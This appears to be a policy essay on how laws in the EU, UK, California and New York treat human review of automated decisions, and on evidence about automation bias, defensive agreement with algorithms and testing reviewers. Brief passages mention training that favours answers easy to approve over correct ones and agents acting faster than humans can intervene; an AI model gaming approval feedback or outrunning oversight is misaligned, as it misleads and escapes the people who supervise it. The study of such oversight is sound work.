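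The exceptions give companies a reason to keep people involved, but mainly where the AI contributes little. A system that materially influences the outcome generally loses the exemption, so a company that wants less paperwork must give up much of what the AI could add.

The exception for detecting departures from past decisions leaves more room for collaboration. An official first completes an assessment, and the software then flags that it differs from similar cases. The official can change the decision after "proper" review, which the Commission interprets as a comprehensive review that also considers the evidence behind the first assessment. This resembles the accounting protocol in which people record their own estimate before seeing the AI's. The law places fewer requirements on this useful form of collaboration, as long as the software doesn't profile anyone.

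### Europe's limits on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. One of the regulation's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that this includes explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data.

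Article 22 doesn't apply if a person makes the decision, so a bank can avoid these duties by giving a loan officer a real role. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the officer's oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture." The officer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities also advise organisations assessing a system's privacy risks to record how much people are involved and at what stage.

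The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 narrowed this way out. A woman in Germany was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit information agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

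After SCHUFA, a human signature at the lender doesn't necessarily take the agency's score outside Article 22. The judgment makes nominal review less useful as a legal defence, but the court set no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. If loan officers depart from the score in only 1% of cases, they may be rubber-stamping it, or the score may be right in the other 99%. The lender would need records of how officers reached their decisions to show which is true.

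In November 2025, the European Commission proposed easing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, described the change as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have let a company argue that automation was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. That would have made full automation easier to justify and given companies less reason to add a person to avoid Article 22.

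Member states have resisted the change. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), it appeared to be missing from the first compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported that a group led by Germany and Poland had blocked a later text in June. Member states agreed a position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Council still has to negotiate with the Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

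In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto ask what human intervention is supposed to achieve under these laws. It could reduce errors or make someone accountable, but a person's presence alone guarantees neither. They suggest measuring the quality, timing and expertise of human input instead of assuming it works. A regulator that measured these would need evidence about the reviewer as well as the software.

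### Britain and California define human involvement

The UK now permits automated decisions more widely than the EU does. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision." Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how much the organisation relied on profiling to reach the decision.

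British organisations may now generally make solely automated decisions if they have an ordinary legal basis for using the data. They must tell people about significant decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If a bank refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants and a tenth of them ask for human intervention, its officers handle 30 files, rather than the 1,000 they would handle if they reviewed every application in advance. The British rules therefore favour full automation with human review on request, and give organisations less reason to employ someone just to sign off decisions.

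Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, including health information such as the plumber's hospital stay. The bank would usually need the plumber's explicit consent for its software to consider the stay without human involvement. This gives the bank a reason to let an officer handle that part of the case, but the bank could also comply by leaving the stay out of the decision.

California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test in its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which cover significant decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. From January 2027, businesses using the technology for these decisions must tell people beforehand, explain how it works on request, and usually let them opt out. A business does not have to offer some opt-outs if it lets people appeal to a qualified person.

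The regulations apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must meet three conditions:

- They must "know how to interpret and use the technology's output."
- They must analyse the output and any other relevant information.
- They must have the authority to make or change the decision.

The officer who noticed the plumber's bad year would pass this test, but an officer who only signs off would fail it. On paper, then, California grants relief for collaboration but not for nominal review.

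Earlier drafts would have treated the two alike by covering technology that substantially helps a person decide. The regulator removed that wording in 2025, which made human involvement more valuable to businesses because it can now exempt a decision from the rules. But the business itself first judges whether its reviewers meet the conditions, and an applicant who gets no notice may not know there is anything to challenge.

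### New York City's hiring law in practice

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated tools to hire or promote people. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Companies decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making." The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgement.

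Suppose an employer bases 40% of its decision on an AI score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample. The law applies because the score has the most weight. If the employer reduces the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, the law no longer applies. The quality of the human review doesn't affect this test, so a careless recruiter may avoid an audit if the score's official weight is low enough, while a careful recruiter who gives the score the most weight still needs one.

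In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools because their recruiters had enough discretion. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from those that ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." Their study shows how easily an employer could claim an exemption without anyone checking, but it doesn't show that any employer changed its hiring process to avoid an audit.

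A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that New York City had done little to check compliance. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had also relied heavily on complaints and received only two. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them the employer uses it.

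### Decisions that only a person may make

Some laws rule out full automation by requiring a person to make certain decisions. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that seven US states have passed laws in the past year that require human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or reimbursement.

An early California law, which took effect in 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Health insurers may still use AI to help review requests, but regulators must be able to inspect the tools. Arizona's law, which applies from July 2026, requires a medical director to review such denials individually and "exercise independent medical judgment."

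These laws mainly concern denials, so an insurer can often automate approvals. Suppose software approves 8,000 of 10,000 requests and sends the other 2,000 to clinicians who cost $240 an hour. The reviews cost $120,000 if clinicians spend 15 minutes on each, and $16,000 if they spend two. A law that requires a clinician to decide, but sets no standard for the review, lets the insurer save $104,000 by choosing the two-minute reviews. Rushed reviews are a realistic risk. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through one system.

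Arizona's wording addresses this problem better than requiring a signature would. But as with Utah's draft law, an approval log wouldn't show whether the insurer had complied. An insurer may have to document more when a law requires more of the reviewer.

The EU has adopted a similar rule for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Under a 2024 directive that member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform's human overseers need the authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Without that protection, review may be nominal because reviewers fear the consequences of disagreeing, and record-keeping can't fix that.

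Other laws require a person to be present but let machines do most of the work. Rinehart gives the example of commercial aircraft, which must have a pilot and copilot even though automated systems do much of the flying. Rhode Island requires grocery stores to staff one checkout for every three self-checkouts. Such laws can preserve jobs and provide help when something goes wrong, but they don't ensure that a person contributes to each decision.

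### Which arrangement each rule favours

The table compares what the rules encourage when a deployer wants to comply as cheaply as possible. It leaves out other reasons for choosing an arrangement, such as accuracy and liability.

| Rule | What a person's involvement changes | Cheapest way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Nothing, since oversight is compulsory anyway | Full automation with a supervisor |
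| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system can be exempt if it only does limited tasks | People decide and AI does clerical work |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Restrictions end if the involvement is meaningful | Nominal review, unless someone challenges it |
| UK Act of 2025 | Duties to notify people and offer review end if it is meaningful | Often full automation with review on request |
| California privacy regulations | Duties end if the reviewer meets three conditions | Nominal review, unless someone challenges it |
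| New York City, Local Law 144 | The audit duty can end if the tool has less weight | Nominal review with a low official weight for the score |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Little, if the tool still materially influences the decision | Full automation with review on request |
| Laws on insurance denials | Denial becomes lawful | Automated approvals and nominal review of denials |

Most of the laws that define human involvement don't count nominal review. Nominal review is still often the cheapest option, because a company can easily show that a person was present but not how good that person's judgement was. The company can claim the relief intended for collaboration while paying someone to do little more than sign off.

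The loan example shows when this saves money. Suppose the bank bears only half the cost of errors, because much of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant. Including evidence costs, 1,000 decisions then cost the bank 11,000 dollars under full automation, 13,000 under nominal review and 16,000 under collaboration. If a law requires notices, explanations and appeals for automated decisions, and these cost more than 2,000 dollars, nominal review becomes the cheapest option because it is exempt. Collaboration is also exempt but costs 3,000 dollars more than nominal review. It would be cheaper only if the bank bore more than about 93% of the cost of errors.

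Penalties can remove the cost advantage of nominal review, but they have to be large if regulators rarely detect it. If a regulator has a one in 20 chance of discovering that the bank's reviews are nominal, the penalty must exceed 60,000 dollars per 1,000 decisions for collaboration to be cheaper than nominal review.

Strict enforcement could also push the bank toward full automation. Once nominal review is too risky, the bank compares collaboration at 16,000 dollars with automation at 11,000 plus the cost of the extra duties. It chooses collaboration only if those duties cost more than 5,000 dollars. Without record-keeping costs, the threshold would be 1,500. When the duties cost between 1,500 and 5,000 dollars, the bank automates because of the expense of documenting shared work, as the auditability claim predicts. If a law reserves the decision for a person, the bank can't fully automate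 it, so strict enforcement would move the bank to collaboration, provided it continued to offer the loans.

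## What documentation does to the quality of human review

Lawmakers who require records of human review usually hope the records will improve the review. People who expect to explain a decision may take more care over it. They may also choose whatever is easiest to defend, which depends partly on whether the record includes the AI's advice.

### Answering for decisions made with a machine

In the 1990s, psychologists began using simulated flights to test how people work with automated aids. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept an aircraft on course while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, but it failed to announce six of the 100. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

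The computer also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that their gauges were always right and thought the computer was less reliable than it was. Even so, the computer raised the average number of correct responses overall from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested whether accountability would help by varying which part of a similar task students were accountable for. Students were misled by the computer's mistakes less often when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A bank that holds loan officers accountable for the number of files they finish shouldn't expect the same benefit.

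A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students looked for targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students who were accountable for their performance.

Professionals may respond differently to accountability. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of whether the study held them accountable, checked the automation more. That doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

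The effect also depends on whether people must explain how they reached a decision or answer for how it turned out. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock drew this distinction between process and outcome accountability in a 1999 review. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) summarises the experiments. People who had to explain their process searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities better and were less likely to persist with a failing investment. Outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but helped on tasks that required an overall impression. A loan officer does both kinds of work, since adding up income is analytical and judging whether a bad year was a one-off is less so.

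These results may not carry over to most documentation duties, even though those duties resemble process accountability. Patil and colleagues point out that participants in the experiments usually didn't know which procedures their evaluators preferred. They had to prepare for any question, which encouraged them to consider several sides. Employees usually know what their organisation expects, so they can follow the approved procedure even when it is a poor one.

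*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports from Lerner and Tetlock's review that accountability usually helped most when people learned about it before deciding and didn't know their audience's views. A recorded AI recommendation weakens the second condition, because the officer knows which answer the auditor will see in the file.

Some evidence of this problem comes from outside the laboratory. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead managers to put more emphasis on information acceptable to the people they answered to than on the most accurate information.

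Holding people accountable for both their process and their results may work better. In the forecasting study *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, people who answered for both were more accurate than people who answered for process alone. A bank could similarly check how an officer's overrides turned out as well as read the reasons for them.

### Why agreeing with the machine can be safer

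The experiment with mock jurors suggested that malpractice law can make doctors reluctant to overrule a machine. A bank's records can have the same effect on a loan officer. Suppose each file shows the system's recommendation, the officer's decision and what happened to the loan. If a decision turns out badly, an officer who agreed with the system can point to its recommendation, but an officer who disagreed has a file showing that the system was right. An officer who expects this will practice defensive agreement, siding with the system in close cases even with good reason not to.

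McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build a model of this behaviour. A person chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as refusing or approving a loan. Let *R* be the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid, *D* the cost of approving someone who defaults, and *p* the probability of default. Approving the loan has an expected cost of *p*·*D*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)·*R*. The officer should approve the loan if *p* is no higher than

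*R* / (*R* + *D*).

Now suppose the system recommends refusal, and the officer expects extra blame worth *B* if an override leads to a default. The officer then approves only if *p* is no higher than

*R* / (*R* + *D* + *B*).

In an invented example, a wrongful refusal costs 1,000 dollars, a default costs 4,000, and the officer would pay 5,000 to avoid being blamed for a default. The blame lowers the highest default risk the officer will accept from 20% to 10%. If the officer puts the plumber's risk at 14%, approval has an expected cost of 560 dollars and refusal 860. Approval is better by 300 dollars, but the officer refuses because the blame raises the expected cost of approval to 1,260 dollars for the officer.

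The officer would still override the system for an applicant with a 5% risk. Defensive agreement therefore eliminates the least certain overrides first, which also matter least on average. But if *B* were $45,000, the limit would fall to 2%, and few overrides would remain.

In the model, a person can also be blamed for refusing when the recommendation was to approve. In lending this blame is probably weaker, because the bank rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The record therefore gives the officer a stronger incentive to refuse than to approve.

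McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if people are afraid to override a recommendation to refuse, the system should make that recommendation less often. It could also make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding advice loses information, but the officer can then use the right threshold without worrying about contradicting the system.

A bank could also reduce the blame by judging an override on what the officer knew at the time. If the officer has to record an estimate before seeing the system's, as in the accounting protocol, the officer has to justify agreeing with the system too. An officer who estimated 12% and then accepted a refusal based on the system's 30% would have to explain the change.

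Paperwork can encourage reviewers to agree with the system even if nobody gets blamed. Suppose a bank requires written reasons only for overrides, and an officer needs five minutes to write them. Agreeing then saves five minutes per file. If the bank also requires reasons for a random 5% of agreements, the average saving falls by only 15 seconds. Requiring reasons for every decision removes the difference but takes about 83 hours per 1,000 files. The bank can therefore make disagreeing as easy as agreeing only by adding to the documentation that makes collaboration expensive.

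### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Kentucky's bail courts provide some of the best evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information. After an arrest, a judge takes a few minutes by phone to decide whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. From March 2011, a points system estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. Scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. Judges could hear the risk level but not the score.

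In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but the risk scoring didn't change. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used about 131,000 cases to compare these defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Before the law, judges released 31% of the low-risk and moderate-risk group without money bail. The law raised that share by 15 percentage points, or about half.

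Part of this increase may have come from the information in the risk level, which the law also required judges to consider. This had previously been optional, though Albright estimates that judges already did it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30–40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. The share released without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people facing minor charges with no recorded risk factors, whom judges could already see were low risk.

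Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' liability. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say the decision had followed the state's advice. Officials who depart from a recommendation can face more blame. A Milwaukee district attorney set low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime, and faced calls for removal partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

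The effort of documenting an override is unlikely to explain the change in Kentucky, because judges only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk". But some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature wanted them to, rather than because they feared blame. The data can't fully separate these motives.

In Kentucky, agreeing with the recommendations made judges more lenient, so defensive agreement doesn't always favour caution. Whether it does depends largely on who chooses the recommendation. The state set its cut-off at a score of 14 and so recommended leniency for 90% of defendants. A cut-off of 4 would have matched the rate at which judges were already granting leniency.

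A larger effect on bail doesn't necessarily mean a large drop in the number of people jailed. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that risk assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the tools. Both findings can be true because some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

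Public scrutiny can also make judges follow recommendations more closely without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate at which defendants missed court or committed new offences barely changed.

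### When fewer overrides would help

Defensive agreement is harmful only if the overrides it prevents would have been good. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. For most of these judges, the overrides were no better than random. A record that made judges more reluctant to disagree with the algorithm would probably improve the decisions of this 90%, but it would also prevent good overrides by the other 10%.

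The balance may differ in lending, where the lenders who could adjust a credit model with a slider seem to have added useful information. A bank would therefore do better to find out whose overrides help than to encourage or discourage all overrides.

Being checked can also change which mistakes people make without clearly changing how many. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied tennis officials before and after players gained the right to challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. The data covered 698 men's matches, including 109 from before the change. Officials made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's answer, but they knew a challenge could overturn a call in front of the crowd.

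After the change, officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 points less often for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres in. They seem to have avoided wrong "out" calls partly because these are more awkward to correct. An "out" call stops the rally, so if it is reversed, the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument.

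For balls landing within 100 millimetres of the line, the overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with Hawk-Eye challenges, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Tournaments didn't adopt Hawk-Eye at random, but officials also changed their calls within matches after one was reversed, which supports the same explanation. A loan officer whose file might be reviewed could respond similarly, by refusing more people if examiners can spot a bad approval but never learn about a bad refusal.

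Records can also make people rely less on AI. Almog and colleagues describe two related experiments in which people disregarded AI recommendations out of concern for their image, and workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. People may want to appear independent of the AI if their skill is in question, or to be seen following it if they fear blame. An organisation needs to know which concern is stronger before it can predict how its records will affect people's use of AI.

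### Reviewers who stop reviewing

Oversight rules often assume a level of attention that people can't maintain. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people were generally unable to do what the policies asked of them. Reviewers at Cigna reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected, an extreme example of review that would be logged as complete.

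Better AI can make this worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI advice they received. Recruiters with better AI were less accurate than those with worse AI, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to accept the AI's advice automatically. This is a problem for an organisation that upgrades its model but counts on the same amount of human checking.

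Fluent explanations may not solve the problem either. According to Mitchell and colleagues, users can mistake polished writing or citations for signs of accuracy. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents may assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that explanations help only under certain conditions, such as when using them is easier than doing the task unaided.

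Mitchell and colleagues also argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills people need for oversight. People who hand over difficult work have fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and practise judgement. They still have to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they most need those skills. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation.

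Poor review could also make the AI worse. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success, tired users who approve plausible answers give the model bad feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could then favour answers that are easy to approve over correct ones.

Their paper argues for taking the risk seriously but does not measure how fast reviewers lose skill. Some direct evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

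The EU's AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the students in Skitka's experiment knew that their computer made mistakes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also explains why the duty is hard to enforce. Proving that bias affected a particular review usually requires knowing the right decision, and in many cases nobody does. The duty also falls on the provider, although the deployer controls much of what causes the bias, such as workload.

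### Testing review instead of recording it

An organisation can test reviewers by planting errors among their cases, because it then knows the right answers for those cases. Suppose the bank adds 20 wrong refusals to an officer's files over a month, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching applicants. An officer who catches 16 has a measured success rate of 80%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so one month's result is a poor basis for comparing two officers.

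Planted errors also test officers only on the kinds of error the bank thought to plant. An officer may catch every misplaced decimal point and still miss a hospital stay that the form has no field for. Reviewers can learn what the tests look like. Planting may make them more alert, because they encounter more errors. If the system makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, adding 20 more roughly doubles the number that an officer sees.

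Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The table shows three invented officers who each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong.

| Officer | Overrides | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never disagrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Disagrees at random | 100 | 2 | 98 | 116 |
| Catches half the errors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The officer with the most overrides is by far the worst. A low override rate can mean that the model is good or that the reviewer is idle, as with lenders who rarely depart from a credit score. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether disagreement declines over time or as the work gets more complex, but a steady decline is also ambiguous if the model is improving. The bank also needs to know how many overrides were right. It can eventually find this out for loans that officers approved, but not for those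 they refused.

Time per case can expose the worst reviews, such as those at Cigna, but it is less useful for telling adequate reviews from good ones. An expert may need only a minute for a routine file, while a distracted officer can leave one open much longer without reading it. If the bank sets a minimum of three minutes, officers may simply wait until the time is up. People can also look at evidence that contradicts an automated aid and still follow the aid, which *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* calls "looking-but-not-seeing". A log of opened documents would not distinguish this from a careful check.

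Changes in a reviewer's behaviour from case to case are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether reviewers take longer on more complex cases and ask for more information when more is at stake. The officer who requested the plumber's older accounts would leave this kind of evidence. But an officer who knows the bank counts requests can ask every applicant for old accounts and never read them.

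Workload limits address a cause of poor review that the other measures only detect. An officer who handles 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a proper review takes six minutes, the limit should be 80 a day, and the bank needs five officers instead of one. A limit gives officers time for careful review, but they could spend that time on something else. The cost of four more officers also gives the bank a strong reason to stop reviewing cases individually.

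This monitoring is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers may use the data to judge staff. Reviewers would then have another record to protect themselves against. The bank could reduce this risk by responding to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or more training instead of a penalty. It should also not assign review to anyone who benefits from approving the AI's output.

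### Oversight without a reviewer for every case

The fourth link of the claim is that human oversight gets worse when organisations automate. This depends partly on the quality of the review they give up. An organisation that fully automates decisions can still have people check samples, monitor overall results and hear appeals. These checks can provide better oversight than a reviewer who approves every case without reading it.

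Sampling lets people spend longer on fewer cases. The officer with 72 seconds per file needs 20 hours to review 1,000 files. In that time, the officer could spend 12 minutes on each of 100 files chosen at random. If 20 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, there is about an 88% chance that the sample includes at least one of them.

Finding one error is most useful when many errors share a cause. If the system misreads the accounts of everyone who changed their business name, finding a single case can lead the bank to fix the fault and correct the rest. If the errors are unrelated, checking the sample catches only about two of the 20. In the worked loan example, the collaborating officer prevented eight and the nominal reviewer prevented only one.

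Monitoring tracks changes across all decisions. Suppose the bank normally refuses 300 of every 1,000 similar applicants. A rise to 350 would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time, so the bank should ask whether the provider has updated the model or the applicants have changed. But monitoring only the total number of refusals would miss a fault that wrongly refused 50 people and wrongly approved 50 others.

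Appeals bring in information that neither the system nor a hurried officer has. The plumber knows about the hospital stay and has a reason to mention it. An appeal also makes an override easier to defend, because it adds a fact to the file that the system didn't consider. If ten of the 20 errors were wrongful refusals and three of those applicants appealed successfully, appeals would correct more errors than nominal review does in the example. But nobody appeals against a loan that the bank should have refused, and people who don't understand the decision or don't have time may not appeal.

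These methods work best when errors follow patterns and the organisation can reverse them. They are a poor substitute for review before the decision when a mistake, such as a dangerous prescription, does immediate, permanent harm. AI agents can also act too quickly for people to respond. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a risk. An organisation then needs to limit what agents may do without permission, because a person who spots the problem on a dashboard may be too late to stop it.

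Sampling can also address defensive agreement and the loss of skill. If officers decide the sampled files without seeing the system's recommendation, they can't agree with it just to protect themselves, and they get regular practice at judging credit unaided. The bank can compare their decisions with the system's. Where an officer would have approved someone the system refused, the bank won't know which decision was right unless it makes some of those loans and accepts that a few will default.

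## Whether firms are choosing full automation, and why

British financial firms have to keep extensive records, yet they report very little fully autonomous AI. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. If documentation pushed firms toward full automation, the effect should be visible in finance.

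The two regulators repeated the survey in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) and asked firms about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, including the detailed questions about agents.

| What firms' AI agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
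| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Act within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The categories overlap because one firm can have several kinds of agent. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Large firms elsewhere are cautious too. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

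The figure of 2% appears in both surveys, but in 2024 it was a share of all AI uses and in 2026 it was a share of firms, or about two of 105. The matching figures therefore don't show that nothing changed.

Both figures also understate full automation, because even an agent that only follows preset rules can decide cases by itself, such as by refunding any disputed charge under £50. Some of the 46% of firms in the second row probably have agents like that. The 2024 survey also had a category for semi-autonomous systems, which refer critical or ambiguous decisions to people. A lender with such a system might decide 900 of 1,000 applications automatically and send the other 100 to loan officers.

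Counting AI uses also hides how many decisions each one involves. Suppose a bank has 50 AI uses. One blocks suspicious card payments by itself and makes a million decisions a month, while the other 49 each help staff with 1,000 a month. Fully autonomous uses are 2% of the bank's total, but that one use makes about 95% of the decisions.

CIO Dive reports that a survey by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms surveyed, compared with 2% in the British survey. The two surveys covered different firms, but the gap is probably mostly due to different definitions of autonomy.

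Data from online platforms have a better unit of measurement, since they count decisions instead of firms or uses. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit their content moderation decisions to a public database and state whether each one was automated, although the platforms choose the label themselves. Lists of authorised medical devices have a different weakness, since they count products and not how often clinics use them.

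The British evidence also suggests that compliance work can slow automation. According to RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), firms told the Bank of England that cautious risk departments and traditional model validation methods were slowing their deployment of AI. If the most autonomous systems are the hardest to validate, these checks keep people in the process. But these were the opinions of firms that would like lighter rules, and the FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms moving toward autonomy, from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

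British firms also don't seem to find the machine's part of a decision easy to trace. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. A bank in that position may not be able to explain an automated refusal any better than a loan officer could explain their own.

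### Delegation outside regulated finance

For comparison, the AI company Anthropic regularly publishes data on how people use its model, Claude. Its Economic Index sorts conversations into two broad groups. In "automation", a user hands over a task, such as a translation, with little further input. In "augmentation", the user and Claude work on the task together, or the user asks Claude to check work or teach them something.

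In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, was automation. On Claude.ai, its website for individual users, the share was about half. The 77% figure, compared with the 2% in British finance, looks like evidence that firms automate far more when they face fewer rules.

The comparison doesn't work, because Anthropic's "automation" describes how a user gives an instruction, not what happens to the answer. If a loan officer asks Claude to draft a refusal letter, then reads it, disagrees and approves the loan, the conversation still counts as automation. The data also cover only one company's customers, and 42% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 were for personal use rather than work.

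The split also changes quickly. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the share of automation in API use had fallen sharply since November 2025. On Claude.ai, augmentation rose from 52% to 53% of conversations over the same period, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Part of the fall on the API may come from how Anthropic counts. Coding has moved from Claude.ai to the API, where Anthropic's coding tool splits one job into many small requests that are classified separately.

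According to the March report, the share of API traffic for automated trading and market operations at least doubled in three months. Big banks still leave trading decisions to people, so this could mean that AI trades more freely where there is less supervision. However, the category includes monitoring markets and proposing investments, which the banks' agents may do too.
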